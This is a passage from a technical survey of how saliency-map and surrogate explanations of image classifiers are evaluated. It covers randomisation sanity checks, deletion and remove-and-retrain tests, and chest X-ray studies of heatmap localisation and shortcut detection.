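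Their definition also differs from faithfulness. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in real data. The functions f = x₁ and f = x₂ then make the same predictions, but SHAP correctly credits x₁ in the first and x₂ in the second. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP can be uninformative in such a setting, since learning which input the model uses need not narrow its predictions on real data. A heatmap that showed whether a classifier used the horse or the copyright tag could be uninformative in the same way if the two always appeared together. It would still be useful, because the classifier will eventually be given a photo of a horse without a tag.

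### Idealisations and errors

Rudin argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. The no-free-lunch theorem makes this precise by showing that, unless the network is linear, every linear surrogate is wrong by at least d for some input. Rudin adds that if a surrogate disagrees with the network 10% of the time, a user who can't tell which cases are wrong can't rely on any single explanation. Anyone looking for faults also has to check two models instead of one. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

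Some critics go further and claim that any match between an explanation and the network's reasoning is due to chance, according to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025). This claim is too strong for the eight methods, because they compute their attributions from the network's outputs or gradients. For example, the surrogate x₁ + x₂ − 1 matches AND over half the square because the two have the same formula there.

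Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies to the broader argument that surrogates probably give little understanding because they compute a different function from the network and do not always agree with it. Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both faults but denies that such explanations give little understanding, because successful scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, for example, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature by treating the molecules as if they did not interact. They do, and more accurate equations account for this, but the law still helps people understand how gases behave.

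Fleisher argues that LIME's inaccuracies can serve the same purposes as the law's. They make the account simple enough to follow, mark some factors as unimportant by setting them to zero, and direct attention to one pattern among many. Greying out everything except a cat's face exaggerates the face's importance, since the rest of the image has some effect on the network's calculations. The exaggeration is useful if that effect is small.

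*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that the interpretable models Rudin prefers are themselves simplifications of the world. That is true, but a surrogate adds a layer of error that interpretable models don't have, because the user has to worry about how well the surrogate fits the network as well as how well the network fits the world.

Fleisher's reply defeats the claim that a false explanation can't give understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular heatmap gives understanding. Fleisher concedes that current methods often disagree and that successful uses may be rare. Physicists also know roughly when the gas law fails, for instance at high pressure, whereas heatmaps usually come without information about when they fail.

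Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that an idealisation is not a problem merely because it is false, but asks for tests that separate useful idealisations from misleading ones. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This made the calculations easier but attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The nitrogen model distorted something that affected its result, unlike the gas law, which distorts only what makes little difference.

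One of Sullivan's tests is to remove everything that an explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the network's decision stays the same. Occlusion fails this test on the OR function. It gives both inputs an attribution of 0, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley values pass because they treat neither input as irrelevant, although they still can't distinguish OR from AND. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested LIME or SHAP this way, but doubted that they would pass reliably, because other researchers had made both methods hide the input that mattered most to a model. Another of Sullivan's tests requires only that the surrogate give the same outputs as the model. LIME and SHAP fall short of this, and Sullivan cites work in which the best method agreed with the model only about 85% of the time and LIME often scored lower.

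For LIME, at least, a program could easily supply part of the missing warning. It could set aside some of the altered copies, fit the surrogate to the rest, and report how well the surrogate predicts the network's output on the copies set aside. As far as Han and colleagues know, implementations of LIME do not do this, so a surrogate can overfit a small number of copies without the user knowing.

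## Two tests of whether a heatmap follows the network

If a heatmap shows what a network depends on, changing the network should change the heatmap, and removing the highlighted regions from the image should change the network's output. Researchers have developed a test for each expectation. The tests work on any heatmap method, including guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, and don't require a person to decide what the heatmap should show.

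### Resetting the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps from a trained network with heatmaps from the same network after replacing its learned weights with random numbers. They randomized the top layer, which computes the logits, and then each layer below it in turn, until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They also randomized single layers and left the rest intact, with similar results.

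They measured similarity in several ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares how two heatmaps order the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares average values, contrast and structure patch by patch. Another measure compares the directions of the edges in the two heatmaps.

Resetting the network's weights substantially changed the gradient's heatmaps. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's heatmap by guided backpropagation's, hardly changed even when every weight was reset. The researchers counted Grad-CAM as passing, but by SSIM its heatmaps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did, so whether it passes depends on the similarity measure.

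In heatmaps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, a bird's outline was still visible after several steps. The rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they included them. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 4, −3, 2 and −1 before the reset and 4, 3, −2 and −1 after it. The rank correlation is 1 without signs but only 0.2 with them. Someone looking at a heatmap of absolute values would see no change, although half of the pixels had switched between evidence for the class and evidence against it.

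Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced the surviving outline to the last step of integrated gradients. This step multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, which contains the picture itself and doesn't depend on the weights. Without the multiplication, the heatmaps looked random from the third reset onwards, and their SSIM fell by almost half. The researchers recommend looking at heatmaps made both with and without it.

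In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues trained one network on the correct labels and another on randomly shuffled ones, until the second matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of its training images. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing, so it could only have memorised the training labels. Heatmaps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM differed considerably between the two networks. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation differed too, but for the second network they still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, which a viewer could easily take for a sensible explanation.

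### Why guided backpropagation draws edges

An edge detector uses no trained network, yet its output looks very much like a guided backpropagation heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues showed how convolution alone can produce this resemblance.

Suppose a filter with weights (−1, 0, 2) slides along a row of pixels, and the network's score is the sum of its outputs after the ReLU. The pixels have brightness 1 on the left and 0.1 on the right. Away from the boundary between the halves, the filter's output is positive and every pixel has a gradient of −1 + 0 + 2 = 1. At the two positions that straddle the boundary, the output is (2 × 0.1) − 1 = −0.8, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the four nearest pixels have gradients of 2, 2, −1 and −1. The heatmap is therefore flat except at the edge, although nobody trained the filter to find edges. Guided backpropagation gives the same numbers here, because no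 negative signal reaches a ReLU during the backward pass.

This doesn't explain why guided backpropagation gives a clear picture from a deep random network when the ordinary gradient gives noise. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved that with enough random filters in a single convolutional layer, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever logit it starts from.

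A small example shows why. A two-pixel patch is represented by an arrow along the first axis, and eight filters by arrows of length 1 spaced 45 degrees apart. Only the filters at 0, 45 and −45 degrees respond to the patch, and in this example the signals they receive back from the logit are 1, −1 and 1. The ordinary gradient adds the arrows with those signs and gets (1, −1.41), which points well away from the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal and gets (1.71, −0.71), which is much closer to the patch's direction. With many filters, the sideways parts cancel out and only the patch's direction remains. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extended this result to several other methods that discard negative terms during the backward pass.

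In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out and the outlines remain. Nie and colleagues also made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 labeled it a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient's heatmap changed a great deal, but guided backpropagation's looked almost the same for both labels.

### Disputes over the randomisation test

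Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may explain guided backpropagation's failure. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a good heatmap of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a heatmap of a random network may too. The two heatmaps would then match even if the method followed each network correctly.

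They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. One task paired two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Five classes, including espresso, could determine the label, and five others, including baboon, were irrelevant. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. With random weights, guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs. With the trained network, it highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon. Guided backpropagation also passed when the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and when the network had to name either a digit or a shape drawn beside it.

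The evidence consists of example heatmaps rather than measured similarities, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. It is also compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, who found that the convolutional layers determine which patches reach the heatmap. Training on the pairs may have made those layers filter out baboons. Guided backpropagation could then show what the network ignores for every class but still explain poorly why it chose one class over another.

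Other objections concern the cascade. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that resetting the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank both before and after the reset. Strong responses also tend to stay influential under random weights. If one group of units responds ten times as strongly as another group of the same size, then by their theorem the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a positive total is at most about 3%. Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Resetting one such layer in a ResNet-34 left the network's logits strongly correlated with the original ones, so its heatmaps should be expected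 to stay similar.

SSIM has a fault of its own, which is that it rewards noise. Leaving out small constants, one of its factors is

2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of matching patches in the two heatmaps and σ_AB is their covariance. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.6, the factor is 0.6. If either heatmap is random speckle, the expected covariance is 0 and so is the factor, which the test treats as a perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, so part of their good score may have nothing to do with following the weights.

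Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. One version averages each method's heatmaps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and resets the layers from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods did worse under it, while guided backpropagation's results barely moved. The other version resets the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes:

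(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained,

where H is the entropy of the heatmap's values, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over their range. A rise from 2 to 2.5, for instance, gives 0.25. Under this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. The revised tests are not clearly right either. In some settings, a heatmap of random numbers ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, though by small margins.

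Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested produced heatmaps that changed to some extent when they reset the network. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether a method's heatmaps change at all, not to rank the methods whose heatmaps do. Researchers still run it for this limited purpose, as *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) does on VGG-16.

Passing is weak evidence that a heatmap explains the network, because a program could pass by using the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and displaying the resulting speckle, which explains nothing. A failure is more informative, provided that the reset changed the network's behaviour and the correct heatmap should have changed with it. In that case, the heatmap can't help anyone find a fault in the weights that the researchers reset, because it would have looked the same without them.

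### Deleting the highlighted pixels

The deletion test changes the image without changing the network. The usual method compares heatmaps with boxes that people have drawn around objects, so it penalises a correct explanation if the network relies on something unexpected, such as the road beneath a car. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the deletion test to avoid this problem.

The procedure removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the network's confidence in the class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower scores are better. For example, if confidence starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as each quarter of the image is removed, the area is 0.325. If a worse heatmap ranks the same quarters in the opposite order, confidence might go from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and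 0.1, for an area of 0.675.

Insertion instead starts with an empty or heavily blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharply focused heatmaps tend to do well on deletion, and more spread-out ones on insertion, where secondary details help to rebuild the object. It treats deletion as the better test because the early deletion steps stay close to the real image.

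Because deletion is cumulative, it can expose occlusion's failure on photographs with two dogs, where either dog alone is enough for the network to predict "dog" confidently. Deleting in occlusion's order might leave both dogs until last, so the curve would stay high.

Guided backpropagation does surprisingly well here. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and replaced up to 30 of the highest-ranked regions in each with blurred copies. Confidence fell faster when they used guided backpropagation's ranking than when they used rankings from the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients. They take this as a reason to distrust the randomisation test. Zheng and colleagues likewise argue that guided backpropagation shows which parts of the input the network uses, even though it doesn't score their importance.

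An ordinary edge detector might also do well on the deletion test. Objects usually have more edges than their backgrounds, so blurring the patches with the most edges would probably lower the confidence of any competent classifier. A good deletion score therefore shows that the ranking of patches is useful for this network, but not that the method got the ranking from the network.

### Images the network has never seen

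Removing pixels means putting something else in their place. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a network might confidently label an oval region restored to a plain grey canvas as a balloon. They used a blurred canvas for insertion to avoid sharp borders. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings. In either case, confidence may fall because the altered image looks strange rather than because the original content is gone.

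*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tries to solve this with a method called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. The new networks have trained on images with blank patches, so if their accuracy falls, the missing pixels probably contained information that the remaining ones did not. The test takes a lot of computation because the paper repeats the training five times for each method and each amount of removal.

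*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports ROAR results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did badly. When they were used to choose which pixels to remove, accuracy didn't fall until 70% were gone. Grad-CAM did much better. The researchers suspected that its smoothness helped, and when they smoothed the heatmaps from their own method, those scored about as well as Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry heatmaps. One likely reason is that scattered missing pixels are easier to guess from their neighbours than the pixels in a large hole.

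*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue to the image's class. For example, if a heatmap traces the outline of a bird, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole.

A more basic problem is that ROAR tests a new network rather than the one the heatmap was meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR's result as a better indication of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a faithful heatmap would highlight the tag, and ROAR would delete it from every picture. The new network would then learn to recognise the horse itself, so accuracy would hardly fall and the faithful heatmap would score badly.

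### Seven methods on breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tests how much the choice of replacement matters on a medical network. It uses 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Of these, 792 were for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The network passes each slice of a scan through a vision transformer and combines the results with a second, smaller transformer.

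Two of the seven heatmap methods were Grad-CAM and a close relative, HiResCAM, which multiplies activations by gradients at each position instead of averaging the gradients first. The other five use attention, the weights that determine how strongly each image patch draws on every other patch. Last-layer attention displays the weights from the final layer, and attention rollout combines them across layers. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR also use gradients, which ties their heatmaps to a chosen class.

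The researchers removed patches in steps of 5%, using four methods. Black masking and white masking filled the patches with values outside the range of the test scans. Minimum-intensity masking used the darkest value in each scan. Attention masking made the transformer leave the patches out of its calculations, without replacing them. The table gives some of the deletion scores, averaged over the three classes.

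| Order of removal | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and random removal 0.355, a difference within the margin of error. With attention masking, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. Nearly all of the change between the two versions came from random removal. The black patches were apparently so unlike anything in a real scan that they disrupted the network wherever they were placed. A network that divided its confidence equally among the three classes would score about 0.33, close to every score in the black column. Someone who ran only the black-masking version might conclude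 that Grad-CAM's heatmaps contained almost no information about the network.

Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled choice, because it preserves the brightness of the remaining image and adds no false values to the network's input. It can't be used in convolutional networks, whose filters need a value at every position. Minimum-intensity masking also separated Grad-CAM clearly from random removal, so a less extreme replacement value may be a reasonable substitute.

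The change in the random scores is stronger evidence than the change in ranking that the paper emphasises. Although the ranking of methods varied with the masking, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the best two under all four kinds, and the differences between them were always well within the margin of error.

The network did not perform very well. It classified 57% of the test samples correctly and detected only 53% of the malignant cases. Its area under the ROC curve averaged 0.73 over the three classes. This area is the chance of ranking a random case of a class above a random case from outside it, and guessing would give 0.5. A heatmap can describe a poor network faithfully, so the poor performance doesn't invalidate the test. But the same methods might not do best on a stronger network, and 116 test samples from one dataset aren't enough to tell.

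Part of Grad-CAM's success came from using information about which class to explain. Last-layer attention and attention rollout produce one heatmap per scan, whatever the class, and scored 0.407 and 0.413 with attention masking. For a fairer comparison, the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over all three classes. Its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 for random removal. Gradient attention rollout went from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as the plain attention methods. The averaged versions also used the absolute values of gradients, so the loss of class information may not account for the whole change. Even so, a comparison that ignores this difference would favor methods that use class information over those that don't.

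A deletion score that is low compared with random removal under the same masking is evidence that the highlighted patches matter to this network's confidence. It doesn't show that the heatmap is the only correct one, since Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout scored almost the same but looked visibly different on scans with no lesion. It also doesn't show that the network recognised a disease. On malignant scans, most of the class-specific heatmaps highlighted the lesion but their scores differed widely, and a heatmap that highlighted a scanner artefact could score very well if the network relied on that artefact. A high deletion score counts against a heatmap only if removing the patches in some other order, under the same masking, would give a lower score.

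## Chest X-ray heatmaps: missed findings and undetected shortcuts

When an X-ray is labeled "pneumothorax", a radiologist will expect the heatmap to mark where air has leaked around the lung. Deletion scores can't show whether it does, because they check the heatmap only against the network's output. The 2022 benchmark CheXlocalize compares heatmaps with radiologists' outlines.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

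The CheXlocalize study used networks trained on CheXpert, a collection of more than 220,000 chest X-rays whose labels name findings but don't locate them. On a test set of 668 X-rays, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, including enlarged hearts, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), lung lesions, and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Three other radiologists did the same task to show how closely people agree.

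The seven heatmap methods were Grad-CAM, its relatives Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. The researchers thresholded each heatmap to make a mask and measured the mask's overlap with the outline as an IoU, the score that Network Dissection uses. They also measured the hit rate, the proportion of cases in which the heatmap's highest value fell inside the outline. For comparison, the second group of radiologists marked the single point that best represented each finding.

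Grad-CAM on the DenseNet-121 network generally did best, but its average IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists'. Its average hit rate was 29.4% lower, at about 0.57 compared with their 0.814. The radiologists' highest average IoU was only 0.720, for enlarged hearts, and Grad-CAM's IoU was higher than theirs for atelectasis and for consolidation, in which fluid fills part of the lung. Accurate classification did not guarantee a good heatmap. The network detected support devices with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hit rate for them was only 0.355, compared with 0.933 for radiologists.

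The heatmaps matched small and irregular findings least well. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% below the radiologists'. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM's grid had only 14×14 positions, so on a typical X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each position covers a square about 143 pixels across. If the mask were exactly one such square and a nodule 50 pixels wide lay entirely inside it, the IoU would be only 0.12. The coarse grid also makes long, thin or ragged findings hard to match. In the researchers' regressions, the IoU was 0.566 higher for the largest example of a finding than for the smallest, and 0.425 lower for the most elongated than for the least.

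Overlap also tended to be better when the network was more confident. The rank correlation was 0.285 over all ten findings and 0.690 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Part of this correlation came from how overlap was calculated. The calculation blanked the heatmap when the network's probability was below a cutoff, so any finding the network missed got an IoU of 0. When localisation was measured by hit rate, higher confidence was associated with better localisation for only four of the ten findings.

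A heatmap can also score well just because a finding usually appears in the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around each highlighted area, then moved the box elsewhere without changing its size. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's position scored higher than the best alternative position for only two of eight findings, whereas radiologists did so for four to seven. On another dataset, a box in a fixed position counted as locating every enlarged heart.

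### A bad heatmap or a bad cue

Poor overlap has at least two possible causes. The network may rely on the lesion while the heatmap marks something else, which is a reason to discard the heatmap method. Or the network may rely on something other than the lesion and the heatmap may show this correctly, in which case the network is what should be discarded. The CheXlocalize paper acknowledges that its measures cannot distinguish these cases.

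Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, imagine a network that detects fractures entirely from side markers, the small "L" or "R" that shows which side of the patient is which. It resembles the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag. A heatmap that highlighted random pieces of bone would score better than one that correctly highlighted the marker, because it would sometimes hit a fracture by chance.

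To separate the two causes, a tester has to change the image and run the network again. Suppose the lesion is in the lung but the heatmap marks a corner of the image. If covering the lesion lowers the logit and covering the corner doesn't, the heatmap is wrong. If the results are reversed, the heatmap is right and the network is using the wrong cue. Covering random areas of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from the covering itself. If covering either area alone has no effect, the tester should also cover both together, as with the photograph of two dogs.

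Qiu found that a heatmap method can score well on overlap but poorly on agreement with the effect of covering patches. PACE multiplies a class heatmap by a map of how unusual each patch is compared with the same position in other X-rays. In an exploratory comparison, it improved on Grad-CAM by a strict measure of overlap, but of the three methods tested, it agreed least with the effect of covering patches.

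### COVID-19 classifiers that recognised the source

In 2020, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The groups often took positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what they learned. They used 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from one American hospital. A second dataset came from hospitals in a single region of Spain.

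DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The gap remained when the researchers used simpler networks and when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

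The researchers made heatmaps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted side markers, arrows, image borders or the diaphragm. In one COVID-19 image, the brightest areas were the bottom corners. Radiologists don't normally use these areas to look for COVID-19, but marker style and patient position differed between the sources.

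A highlighted border does not show what it is about the border that matters. DeGrave and colleagues therefore used generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. One generator, G, learned to make negative X-rays look like positive ones, and another, F, learned the reverse. Training also penalised

‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁,

the total difference between an X-ray x and the same X-ray after conversion in both directions. This encouraged the generators to preserve the rest of the image.

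The generators made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but they also changed the markers and borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the converted images to the new class, so the changes together were enough to reverse the prediction, but this did not show which of them was responsible. The generators had learned how the two sets of images differed, not which differences the classifiers used.

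To test single cues, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. When they copied a side marker from a positive image to a negative one, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, a change in probability from about one in a million to almost 50%. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it more. The opposite swap lowered the log odds from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of about 99%. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the probability from about 0.001% to 0.8%. These edits to a few images confirm that the networks used the cues the heatmaps had highlighted, but only the first edit came close to changing the diagnosis.

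Testing at another hospital would not expose every such shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays entered from the front or the back, in images from new hospitals. If such a cue is correlated with COVID-19 in the same way at both hospitals, using it raises the network's test score at both.

Others had found similar faults. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 X-rays from three institutions and found that a pneumonia network sometimes relied on side markers. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) describes a clinical review of 500 Grad-CAM heatmaps for COVID-19 predictions. Many of the heatmaps emphasised bone and soft tissue instead of the lungs.

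### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues already suspected that the networks were recognising the source, and the markers were easy to see. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such a system might seem to behave well on a few X-rays, but that the problems become clear only over many.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who didn't know about it. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of prepubertal children, one of five age classes. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to images the network had put in other classes.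 They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the tagged class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the shortcuts.

The researchers compared heatmaps using SSIM, a measure of image similarity. For tagged hand X-rays, heatmaps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored 0.65–0.67 against an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag, and guided backpropagation scored 0.81. Someone who knew to check tagged images could therefore have found the shortcut. But heatmaps from normal networks also scored 0.46–0.61 against the ideal one, so a highlighted tag did not prove that the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it.

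To imitate an unsuspected shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on X-rays without the tag. The heatmaps' similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but 0.35–0.39 for the other three methods. They conclude that the heatmaps would not alert a user to the shortcut. The scores clearly support this only for guided backpropagation, since a score of 0.35 means the heatmaps did differ. However, a user normally has no shortcut-free network for comparison, and noisy heatmaps from two normal networks might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some explanations may.

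Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a network that relied on a shortcut, people who saw only its predictions gave a median rating of 4. SmoothGrad heatmaps lowered the median to 3, so people were somewhat more cautious but typically did not reject the network. The median was the same whether or not people had been warned about possible shortcuts. It fell to 2 only when people had been warned and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures a network's sensitivity to a named concept.

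### Plausible heatmaps for wrong predictions

Heatmaps could still be useful in a hospital if wrong predictions tended to come with implausible ones. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On CheXlocalize cases, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for the DenseNet and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. The researchers measured each heatmap's plausibility as

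E = (share of the attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers).

For example, if the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, E is 1.5. A heatmap with the same value everywhere scores 1.

Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false, depending on the network and site. The DenseNet's median E was 1.55–1.67, with little difference between correct and false findings. Chapagai and colleagues point out that a confident false positive also comes from strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest.

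The network's confidence was a modest but more reliable guide, separating correct findings from false ones with an AUC of 0.61–0.69. Adding E raised this by no more than 0.011 at any site, and it made the DenseNet's error detection worse in Hanoi. Heatmaps more concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so a rule learned at the training hospital was backwards in Hanoi. E is a coarse measure that would not penalise a heatmap for highlighting the wrong lung, and a finer one might do better. But it corresponds to the quick check a busy reader might make.

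### A map that is exact by construction

MedicalPatchNet is designed so that nobody has to estimate each region's contribution afterwards. Wienholt and colleagues divide a 512×512 X-ray into 64 patches, run the same network on each patch separately and average the results. If zᵢ is patch i's logit for a finding, the logit for the whole X-ray is

Z = (1/64) Σ zᵢ.

For example, with four patches, logits of 6, 1, −1 and −2 would give Z = 1, and the first patch would contribute 1.5. A map of the patches' logits therefore shows exactly what each patch contributed, as with BagNet.

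MedicalPatchNet was almost as accurate as an ordinary version of the same network, EfficientNetV2-S. Its average AUC was 0.907 against 0.908 over the ten CheXlocalize findings, and 0.902 against 0.911 over all 14 CheXpert labels. Pneumonia was the main exception, though larger patches improved performance on it. MedicalPatchNet also cannot combine evidence from distant patches, such as an enlarged heart and cloudiness in both lungs, which together suggest congestion.

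The table gives some of the hit rates that Wienholt and colleagues report. The average covers all ten findings.

| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM on EfficientNetV2-S | MedicalPatchNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.972 | 0.376 | 0.269 |
| Consolidation | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.482 |
| Lung lesion | 0.850 | 0.216 | 0.564 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 0.195 | 0.794 |
| Support devices | 0.933 | 0.272 | 0.668 |
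| Average | 0.814 | 0.376 | 0.485 |

MedicalPatchNet did better on average, although the figures for lesions and pneumothorax come from few cases. Grad-CAM had the higher IoU on correctly detected findings (0.227 against 0.164). Because MedicalPatchNet's map comes directly from the network's calculation, its low hit rate for enlarged hearts mostly reflects where this network finds its evidence, not a failure of the map. Wienholt and colleagues suggest that people mark the whole heart, whereas networks rely on the edges that best distinguish an enlarged one.

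The map can also reveal local shortcuts. In one X-ray that the network wrongly classified as showing a pneumothorax, it traced a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Grad-CAM also highlighted the tube, but less clearly. A shortcut that affects the whole image, such as one manufacturer's characteristic contrast, would be spread over every patch and easy to miss. Only the coarse map is exact, because the smoother versions average the results for many shifted copies of the X-ray.

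### Training for better-looking heatmaps

Explanation-guided training keeps an ordinary network but teaches it to produce heatmaps that match people's outlines. In its usual form, it minimises

L_prediction + λ L_explanation,

where the first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises heatmaps that stray from the outline, and λ sets the balance between them. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this changes what a network relies on. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and planted one of three shortcuts, which were a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background and a colour cast over the whole image. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images. In the main test, the shortcut was random, so a network that relied on it would lose accuracy.

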